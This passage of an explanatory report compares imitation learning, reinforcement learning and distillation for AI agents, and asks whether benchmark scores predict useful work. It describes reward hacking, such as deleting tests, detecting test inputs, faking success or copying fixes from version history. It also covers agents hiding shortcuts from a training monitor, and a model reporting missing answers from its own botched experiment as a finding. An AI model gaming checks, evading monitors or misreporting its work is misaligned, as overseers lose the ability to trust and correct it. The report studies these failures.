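| Skywork-SWE | 32 billion | Copying a stronger model | 6.4% | 38.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 32 billion | Copying a stronger model | About 7% | 36.6% |

The models, scaffolds and training tasks all differ, so the table can't show which method is better. But it does show that a developer with access to a stronger model could reach about the same score without RL, and with a smaller model. RL doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher, which matters most to developers who already have the strongest model. All these scores are far below what the leading models reached in 2026.

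Better filtering can also improve imitation. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to imitate 10,000 runs by a stronger model, half of which had failed, and it scored 28.5 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Training on only the 5,000 successes gave 30.9 percent. The score rose to 32.2 percent when the failures were put back and another model marked the harmful steps, so that the student saw those steps without learning to reproduce them. The extra 1.3 points are a small but statistically significant gain, even though the marking model found only 28 percent of the harmful steps in a check against human labels.

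Wang and colleagues also compared filtered imitation with two offline RL methods, which learn from rewards on recorded runs without collecting new ones. Filtered imitation reached 18.0 percent with 2,000 runs, while one of the offline methods reached 17.0 percent with 1,800. This fits the view that much of RL's advantage comes from new runs collected during training, though the comparison is too small to confirm this.

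### New abilities or better odds?

If an agent's success rate rises from 30 to 60 percent, it may have learned to solve new problems, or it may be solving the old ones more often. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a measure to separate the two, called pass@(k,T). Like ordinary pass@k, it is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, but each run is limited to T rounds of interaction. The limit on rounds matters because some tasks require several steps within a single run. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent that doesn't already know the answer must look up the director and then search for that person. With one search per run, even a thousand runs might not help.

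Zhai's team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 200 search questions. They trained one to imitate expert runs, which they had built from the dataset's notes on where to find each answer, and the other with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the number of test questions, out of 100, that each model solved at least once in 64 runs of up to five searches each.

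| Type of question | Before training | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, with no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| A second search that depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the last type, the RL model solved nine questions that the imitation model never solved, and the imitation model solved one that the RL model never did. McNemar's test gives (9 − 1)² / 10 = 6.4, well above the 3.84 needed for significance. Compared with the untrained model, RL gained five questions and lost one, which gives 16/6 = 2.7, below that threshold. The evidence that RL did better than imitation is therefore stronger than the evidence for the paper's main claim, that RL created new abilities. The expert runs may also have been poor examples to copy, and although both methods used the same questions, RL made thousands of attempts at them.

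### Better at recovering, no better at single steps

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the benchmark checklist) looked at individual steps. They chose two tasks where they could score a single action reliably. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid, they could calculate the exact value of every move. In a multi-turn programming task, they scored each version of the code by the share of tests it passed.

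They collected situations from runs by a 4-billion-parameter model before and after RL, half from each. In each situation, they drew 16 actions from both versions and compared the average quality. The RL version's actions were better on average in only 46.8 percent of the programming situations and 42.8 percent of the FrozenLake ones.

Then they forced a wrong action just before the step they were testing. The RL version now chose better in 67.3 percent of the programming situations and 65.7 percent of the FrozenLake ones. It was also more likely to complete the task from there (38.5 versus 22.9 percent in programming, and 51.3 versus 38.6 percent in FrozenLake).

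Training can make an agent worse at single steps and still raise its success rate, as an earlier formula shows. An agent that makes errors in 5 percent of its steps and repairs 60 percent of those errors completes a 20-step task 67 percent of the time (0.98²⁰). If training raises its error rate to 6 percent and its repair rate to 80 percent, it succeeds 79 percent of the time (0.988²⁰). But if the agent has no spare steps for repairs, the same training lowers its success rate from 36 percent (0.95²⁰) to 29 percent (0.94²⁰).

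Zhu and colleagues found much the same pattern when they limited the number of turns. The table shows the share of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in eight runs, with a quarter of the turns and with the full number.

| Task | Before RL, quarter | After RL, quarter | Before RL, full | After RL, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
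| Programming | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| Tool use (BFCL) | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| Database queries | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

When agents could use all the permitted turns, RL improved results on all four tasks. When they had only a quarter of the turns, it made no difference on database queries and made results slightly worse on the other three tasks. Ordinary RL does little to prevent this, because a run gets the same reward whether it passes early or on the last permitted turn. During training on the programming task, the average reward for whole runs rose by 0.331, while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

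The team's remedy, BudgetMix, limits the number of turns in each group of runs to between 10 and 100 percent of the full number, varying the limit between groups, and tells the agent how many turns remain. Compared with ordinary RL, it raised success by an average of 7.5 points when the agent had a quarter of the turns and about one point when it had all of them. Exact rewards for each step also helped in FrozenLake, but they can be calculated for few real tasks.

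The step tests cover one small model on two tasks, and a forced error may differ from the errors an agent makes by itself. But the finding fits the argument for training on the learner's own states, as DAgger does, since an agent that practises has to recover from its own mistakes. It is also a warning for jobs with irreversible actions, because an agent that has become better at fixing mistakes but no better at avoiding them is no safer in those jobs.

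### Why checking can be easier than doing

Practice can help even when recovery from mistakes isn't involved. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studied summary writing, where a model can't take back a word. The training data are pairs of summaries, each labelled with the one people preferred. Developers can train the summary model directly on these pairs, or they can first train a reward model to predict the preferences and then have the summary model practise against it.

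In experiments by Swamy and colleagues, training a model through practice against a reward model consistently worked better than training it directly on the human preference pairs, even with the same data, starting model and optimiser. This is surprising because the reward model learns from the same pairs, so it can't contain any information that wasn't in them, and the summaries written during practice add no new human judgements. Swamy and colleagues also prove that the two methods produce the same summary-writing model under idealised conditions, one of which is that the reward models and the summary-writing models can represent exactly the same set of preferences.

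Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A simple rule takes fewer examples to learn, so the reward model can learn to judge well from too few examples to teach good writing directly. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among models that do well by some simple rule. In their maze analogy, a few examples are enough to learn that a good path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but learning the way through directly would take examples of the right turn at every junction.

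This predicts that practice should stop helping when judging is as hard as doing, and two experiments tested that. When the summaries were only two words long, practice raised the win rate in comparisons by at most about one percentage point. It did not help when the reward was word overlap with a reference summary. A model has to know the reference to measure that overlap, and if it knows the reference, it can copy it.

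They didn't test agents, though they expect the advantage to be larger on tasks that need longer planning. Hidden tests also strengthen the case for practice, because running them on new code provides information that wasn't in any recording, whereas a learned reward model is limited to what it learned from the preference data.

### Collapse

RL can also destroy an ability the model already had. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, trained two small models on 300 tasks that each required several tool calls. After RL alone, one model's score fell from 3.5 percent to zero and the other's from 12.5 to 1.5 percent.

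The cause was a few special tokens that mark where a tool call begins and where a turn ends. RL made these tokens more and more likely, until the first model produced almost nothing else. The model could still use tools on a different benchmark with another format for tool calls, where it scored 24.75 percent, close to its 26 percent before RL.

Alternating RL with imitation prevented the collapse. In the best versions, the first model reached 25.75 percent and the second 23.25 percent. Doing all the imitation before RL was less reliable, as the first model reached 17.25 percent but the second still collapsed to zero. A copy of the first model trained only by imitation scored zero on the benchmark with the unfamiliar format. Both models had fewer than 2 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more stable.

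Small technical choices can also disrupt training. Partway through their project, Golubev and colleagues updated the software that generated the runs, and the new version quietly stopped the model from choosing unlikely words. Scores rose at first, then fell within five to ten rounds, because the update formula assumes that the runs come from the unaltered policy. They also warn against discarding runs that get too long. In many of these, the agent is stuck in a loop, and an agent that is never penalized for looping may do it more.

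### The bill

Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for the larger MiMo-V2.6 model and $0.9 million for the smaller one. Each training step used about 25,000 runs, 16 for each of 1,568 tasks. For the larger model, generating the runs accounted for 43.8 percent of the cost, updating the model 43.5 percent, and grading 12.7 percent.

Xiaomi's spending on reinforcement learning produced large gains on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. The larger model rose from 58.4 to 72.6 percent and the smaller one from 48.7 to 65.7 percent. After training, the smaller model beat the larger one's starting score with less than a third as many parameters.

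Developers also need tasks with environments they can reset and graders they can trust. Golubev and colleagues started with 21,336 tasks and kept about a third. They ran each task's tests 50 times to remove any that gave inconsistent results. Wang and colleagues used language models to write tests for about 26,000 problem reports but got only 2,097 that failed on the old code and passed on the repaired code. These tasks can be reused, so the cost per model falls as more developers share them.

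### Learning to cheat

When an agent finds a way to pass the grader without doing the task, RL reinforces it like any other success. Suppose one of the two passing runs in the worked update had copied its answer from a leaked file. It would still get an advantage of +1.73. The other seven runs, in which the agent attempted the task honestly and passed once, would have an average advantage of (1.73 − 6 × 0.58) / 7 = −0.25. The update would favour copying over attempting the task, even though attempting it sometimes succeeds.

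*Coding or Cheating?* lists shortcuts of this kind in software tasks, such as deleting tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and ending the program early with a signal that it succeeded. An agent may also find the original fix in the project's version history. Developers can close the leaks they know about, but *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that agents find new shortcuts as they improve. Its solution is to have a second model monitor each run during training. The risk is that an agent that hides a shortcut from the monitor still gets the full reward.

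Training a model to have good values before RL may not be enough to prevent reward hacking. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tests versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that had first received "character training" based on rules or values. It reports that after RL on coding tasks with exploitable graders, these versions still hacked new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that no honest solution could pass.

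A learned grader is easier to exploit than real tests. Reddy and Karmakar used GRPO to train a program-writing model against a fixed learned grader. The grader's scores kept rising, while the reward measured by running the programs fell by 90 percent. When they kept retraining the grader on a small stream of real results, the final measured reward was six times as high as with the fixed grader.

Selecting the best of many attempts has the same weakness. In a toy experiment with very short programs, Reddy and Karmakar used a crude learned grader to pick the best of 2,048 candidates. The chosen programs gave the right output on only 10 percent of the test inputs, compared with 83 percent when the researchers chose by running the candidates. Filtered imitation has this weakness too, although filtering only once puts less pressure on the grader.

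### Learning from practice without a reward

Some methods let the agent act for itself but don't need a grader. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts from recordings of an expert doing tasks. At each recorded step, it tries several other actions and observes what happens. One version trains the agent to predict those results. Another has it explain why the expert's action was better, then trains it on both the explanation and the action. For example, an agent that enters an invalid date on a booking site can learn from the error message.

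Both versions beat plain imitation for three models in eight environments. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the better version raised success from 47.3 to 58.6 percent on the simulated store WebShop, from 17.2 to 32.2 percent on a travel-planning test, and from 35.9 to 41.7 percent on τ-bench. On WebShop, an eighth of the demonstrations was enough to beat imitation with all of them.

Zhang and colleagues also ran RL afterwards in three environments. Agents trained with early experience generally finished ahead of those trained only by imitation, and RL on the raw model did worst in all three. Early experience still requires some expert recordings and an environment that can return to each recorded step.

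On-policy distillation replaces the reward with a teacher. *ATOD* (2026) describes the basic method, in which a student model attempts the task and a stronger model supplies the probabilities that it would have given to each token. Training then brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. One common measure of the gap is

gap = sum over the options of student's probability × ln(student's probability / teacher's probability)

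Suppose the student has opened the Denver booking. It assigns a 70 percent probability to cancelling and 30 percent to opening the second booking, while the teacher assigns 5 and 95 percent. The gap is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.05) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.95) = 1.50. If training moves the student to 10 and 90 percent, the gap falls to 0.02. The student gets this correction at the step where it went wrong, whereas GRPO would give it one number for the whole run.

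As with DAgger, the guidance covers states that the student reaches on its own, but a model can label every token, which would tire a person. However, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, found that small mistakes can lead the student into situations that are unfamiliar to the teacher too, so the teacher is least reliable where the student most needs help. They therefore have the teacher take some turns early in training, then gradually withdraw it.

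*State-OPD* (2026) reports a related problem, in which the student's earlier reasoning distorts the teacher's advice. When the teacher based its advice on the current state of the environment instead, the agent succeeded more often and was much less likely to keep repeating a failed action. These methods don't help a developer whose model is already better than any available teacher.

### When is each method worth using?

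Imitation is usually the right way to start, since an agent learns little from RL until it sometimes succeeds. Imitation may also be enough if a stronger model can already do the job and its owner permits copying. A developer can then train on that model's successful runs and avoid most of the cost and instability of RL. On-policy distillation is worth adding when the trained agent keeps getting into situations that those runs don't cover.

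RL is worth the expense when the agent already succeeds some of the time, the environment is easy to reset, and the grader is hard to exploit. Programming tasks with good hidden tests come closest to meeting these conditions. RL also makes sense when there is no better model to copy. If the agent will have few turns or take actions it can't undo, developers should vary the turn limit during training and test single steps as well as whole runs.

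The best results with RL here mostly come from combining it with imitation. Golubev's team began with filtered imitation, and Xiaomi began with a short period of supervised training. Hao's second model shows that training this way before RL isn't always enough, so developers may need to keep mixing in imitation during RL if the agent's tool calls begin to break down.

The airline could train the agent on recordings of its best employees, then let it practise on simulated customers and a copy of the database. It would have to improve the grader first. If the grader checks only the final bookings, an agent that cancels without asking for consent gets the same reward as one that asks. Golubev and colleagues, like many developers, deduct reward for very long runs. If the airline applied a similar deduction to every extra turn, RL would teach the agent to stop asking for consent.

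## Do high scores predict useful work?

Reinforcement learning makes an agent better at whatever its grader checks. Most benchmarks use the same kinds of grader, so an agent's scores may rise faster than its usefulness to someone who needs the whole job done. METR's *Research Update* (2025) measured this gap by grading the same programming work twice, first with automatic tests and then with manual review.

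METR gave an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent passed the maintainers' hidden tests 38 percent of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches (proposed changes to the code) and judged that none could be accepted without much more work.

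Four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. None of the four included adequate new tests, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't do its main job properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch acceptable, about a third of the time the maintainers took to do the whole job. The average for all 15 was 42 minutes. METR calls these estimates very rough. Both projects also have stricter standards than most software projects.

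Four passing patches are also too few to estimate how often a project would accept one. If the project would accept half of all passing patches, a sample of four would contain no acceptable ones about 6 percent of the time.

### What maintainers accept

METR (2026) repeated the comparison with four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. They came from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified and reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

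The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so if maintainers approved 34 percent of a model's patches, its adjusted score was 50 percent.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. METR also tried counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80 percent of the way to being acceptable, a standard that about 85 percent of the human patches met. The models' scores were still roughly half their benchmark scores, so strictness about the last details doesn't explain the gap.

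Some rejected patches were only untidy, but others failed to fix the problem or broke other code. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents. But each agent had only one attempt, which put it at a disadvantage because a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. The result shows that a SWE-bench score of 60 percent didn't mean an agent could finish 60 percent of such repairs without help, but it doesn't show a limit on what the models could do.

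### Tests drawn from paid work

Programming projects differ from most workplaces, so other researchers have built tests from a wider range of jobs. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as nursing, law and property management. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work. Other professionals then compared a model's document, spreadsheet or slides with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. On a public set of 220 tasks, the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the expert 47.6 percent of the time. OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 that December.

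The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released a month after GDPval, produced very different results. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and game design. Reviewers decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects, or about six, and GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7 percent. These rates describe only the agents of 2025; the Center for AI Safety titled its 2026 update *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

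Both tests use paid work and human judges, and both were run on models from the same year, but several differences in design could explain the gap between 47.6 and 2.5 percent. GDPval supplies the files and specifies what to produce, usually an ordinary office document. Many of the freelance projects are much larger and end in a video, a 3D model or a working game. Reviewers of the freelance projects also decide whether a client would accept the work, while GDPval judges only have to say which document they prefer.

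The choice of jobs matters too. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. They argue that a test of leading models should cover the fields where those models will have the most impact, and their own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, finance and biology. Choosing fields this way is sensible for tracking the most valuable uses of AI, but it would be a poor way to estimate how much of all work agents can do. Kan and colleagues are also criticising a test that competes with their own for attention.

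### One employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on its own employees' jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results. Graders scored six models by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its staff, and no model met it on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. GDPx, another test of realistic work, ranks Astra first, so the choice of test can change which model appears more useful.

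The percentages are shares of a rubric, so they have the same weakness as other partial scores. The leading models scored 65 percent in October, but according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have earned their marks on the easier items. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

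In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check that only confirmed that the experiment had run and the report was complete could have passed this work.

The November models had related problems on research tasks. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests they would be poor reviewers of their own work. But two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor, so how good the models' work is judged to be depends on whose standard the grader applies.

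The way Epoch chooses tasks also holds the scores down. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task once agents can do it, agents will always fail most of what remains. The finding that "no model met the standard on any task" therefore covers only the work Epoch still gives to people, and doesn't show that agents do none of Epoch's work.

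### Work that OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI has better data than most employers on how agents perform, because its researchers delegate work to them all day. It reports this data in *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks in inference (running a trained model).

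OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on tasks about a tenth as long as METR's latest time horizon of 27 hours. The comparison is rough because the models may differ and the two organisations may judge success differently.

Naam makes a similar comparison at an 80 percent success rate. Extrapolating METR's trend to September gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). If an agent can do nearly half of three-hour jobs but fails one in five that take 12 minutes, job length probably isn't the main reason it fails. Some of the requests may have been unclear or impossible, and Naam discusses this objection to the comparison.

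### Research, test design and judging arguments

Open-ended research is harder to grade than office work because there may be no agreed result to compare with. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from other researchers' unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves. Those researchers then judged the agents' results and rejected both. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, but Epoch also found that agents did sound engineering and poor research.

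METR added work of this kind to its November update. In one task, models design a new evaluation of AI, and METR's researchers score the design. In another, models judge the quality of philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting, states that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models judged arguments worse than people did.

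The same summary also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level on the design task that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is compatible with the less favourable result if a design can just meet a minimum standard without being one that a researcher would choose to run. The summary is second-hand, so it is weak evidence of exactly where METR drew the line. It seems clear that models are improving, since Kinniment and colleagues also report progress on hard-to-score tasks.

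### Context, review and unclear goals

Missing context is one reason an agent with a high score may disappoint an employer. METR's time-horizon tasks are self-contained, but an employee starts a task already knowing last month's decisions, the client's habits and where the files are. The agent has to find this out or guess. When OpenAI cut some of the context from GDPval's instructions, GPT-5 did worse.

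A gap between scores and useful work can remain even when the agent has all the context it needs. The developers of the two projects in METR's 2025 comparison discuss everything in public, and METR read all the tasks and concluded that none needed private knowledge. The agent could have read the projects' rules on documentation and formatting, but it still broke them.

Review adds a cost that benchmarks leave out. Let v be the time a person spends checking the agent's work, p the share of attempts that are acceptable, and f the time it takes to repair or redo a bad one. On average, handing over the job then takes

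human time = v + (1 − p) × f

Suppose a job takes a person an hour, the agent does it acceptably 65 percent of the time, and a failed attempt is useless. If checking takes 5 minutes, delegation takes an average of 5 + 0.35 × 60 = 26 minutes of the person's time, saving more than half the hour. With the same success rate, if checking takes 45 minutes because the reviewer has to repeat much of the analysis, delegation takes an average of 66 minutes, longer than doing the job alone.

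Work that a program can check has a low v almost by definition, so the same success rate is worth more there. The formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake, and it leaves out the cost of running the agent, which Udinmwen reports can reach $23,000 a day for a single researcher. Time spent on review may help explain why experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI in a 2025 METR experiment, even though the best models at the time could already solve 40 to 52 percent of SWE-bench Verified.

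Unclear goals affect both the agent and the grader. Epoch asked Fable 5.1 to design a graphic and gave it many examples of the house style. The model crammed so much into the chart that it was hard to read, while an Epoch designer produced a simple, clean one. The chart had to be clear enough for Epoch's readers, but nobody had written that requirement down in a form the model could check its work against. Hong and colleagues likewise found better results on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks where the model had to infer a pattern from examples or use judgement.

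These difficulties also make each other worse. An agent that lacks context is more likely to misread a vague request, and its reviewer then has to work out how the agent interpreted the request before checking the result.

### A lasting gap or a delay?

Researchers disagree about whether agents will catch up on this kind of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations.

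The main argument that the gap between scores and useful work will last is that developers train agents with reinforcement learning, which needs many attempts and a dependable reward. Hidden tests can grade a code fix in minutes, but it may take years to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI found signs that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

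Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that this confuses models being worse at something with models improving slowly at it. Todd thinks models are only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to verify. Verifiability is a matter of degree, so developers can use the same training methods with slower feedback, and some of what models learn from checkable tasks carries over to tasks that are harder to check. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

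Todd's evidence comes from several fields:

- On LMCA, a set of more than a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, models score each argument and testers compare the scores with those of experts. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028.
- On a test of research taste, models that design more informative experiments need less computation to reach the same result. Progress sped up around the start of 2026.
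- On a benchmark of realistic legal work from the company Harvey, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026. By November GPT-6.2 completed about 16 percent.

The legal result is the most relevant to useful work because it counts whole tasks. The score improved greatly in eight months, but the agent still failed about 84 percent of the time. The other two tests are weaker evidence than they look because they reduce taste or judgement to a number, such as the computation saved or the distance from an expert's score. A developer could train on that number, so rapid progress on these tests may not carry over to judgements that nobody has scored.

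That objection also partly supports Todd. If experts can score enough examples of any kind of work, developers can train models on those scores, and fewer tasks will count as uncheckable. METR argued similarly in 2025 that the gap between tests and whole-task review is less likely to be a fundamental barrier if language models can judge messy work well enough to supply a reward. The weaknesses of model judges would then matter a great deal.

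### What would separate the two readings

A widening gap between benchmark scores and useful work doesn't by itself show that the gap will last. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 20 to 96 percent over four years. In one case, success on real work starts at 5 percent and follows the same path a year later, so it also reaches 96 percent. In the other, it is always half the benchmark score, so it is still only 48 percent when the benchmark score reaches 96.

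| Year | Benchmark | Real work, one year behind | Gap | Real work, always half | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 15 | 10% | 10 |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 30 | 25% | 25 |
| 3 | 80% | 50% | 30 | 40% | 40 |
| 4 | 96% | 80% | 16 | 48% | 48 |

The gap doubles between the first and second years even though performance on real work is only a year behind. The two cases are easy to tell apart only when the benchmark is nearly saturated.

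The maintainers' reviews are the best attempt so far to measure both lines on the same tasks, and they can't settle the question. METR estimated how much faster the automatic scores rose than the approval rates, in percentage points a year:

| Results included | Difference in yearly gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Only models that were the best when released | 4.1 | 12.1 |
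| All models, Sphinx project only | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| All models, scikit-learn project only | −12.1 | 10.0 |

The first row suggests that approval was rising more slowly, but the difference isn't significant at the usual 5 percent level. Leaving out GPT-5 makes the difference smaller and much less certain, and on scikit-learn the estimate has the opposite sign.

Repeating that study with current models would be much more informative. SWE-bench Verified is now nearly saturated, which corresponds to the fourth year in the example. If maintainers approved the newest models' patches about as often as human ones, the 2025 gap was a delay. If they still rejected half of the patches that passed the tests, the two kinds of ability would look more separate. Testers would also need new tasks to rule out contamination.

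Epoch's staff tasks could provide the same evidence for other work if Epoch keeps some tasks and rubrics fixed and continues to report results on tasks that models have mastered. The top average rose from 65 percent in October to 82 percent in November, which favours Todd's reading if the tasks and grading stayed the same. But Astra averaged 65 percent in both rounds, under different version numbers, so not every leading model improved.

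Another approach is to measure how much time agents save people instead of grading the agents. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

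This design counts the time people spend giving context, checking work and repairing mistakes, which a pass rate omits. The pilot compared two models, so it can't show how much either helps compared with working alone. Its task also has a result that a stopwatch can measure. A similar trial would test the disputed kind of work directly if participants wrote a research plan or a legal opinion and experts judged the results without knowing which model had helped.
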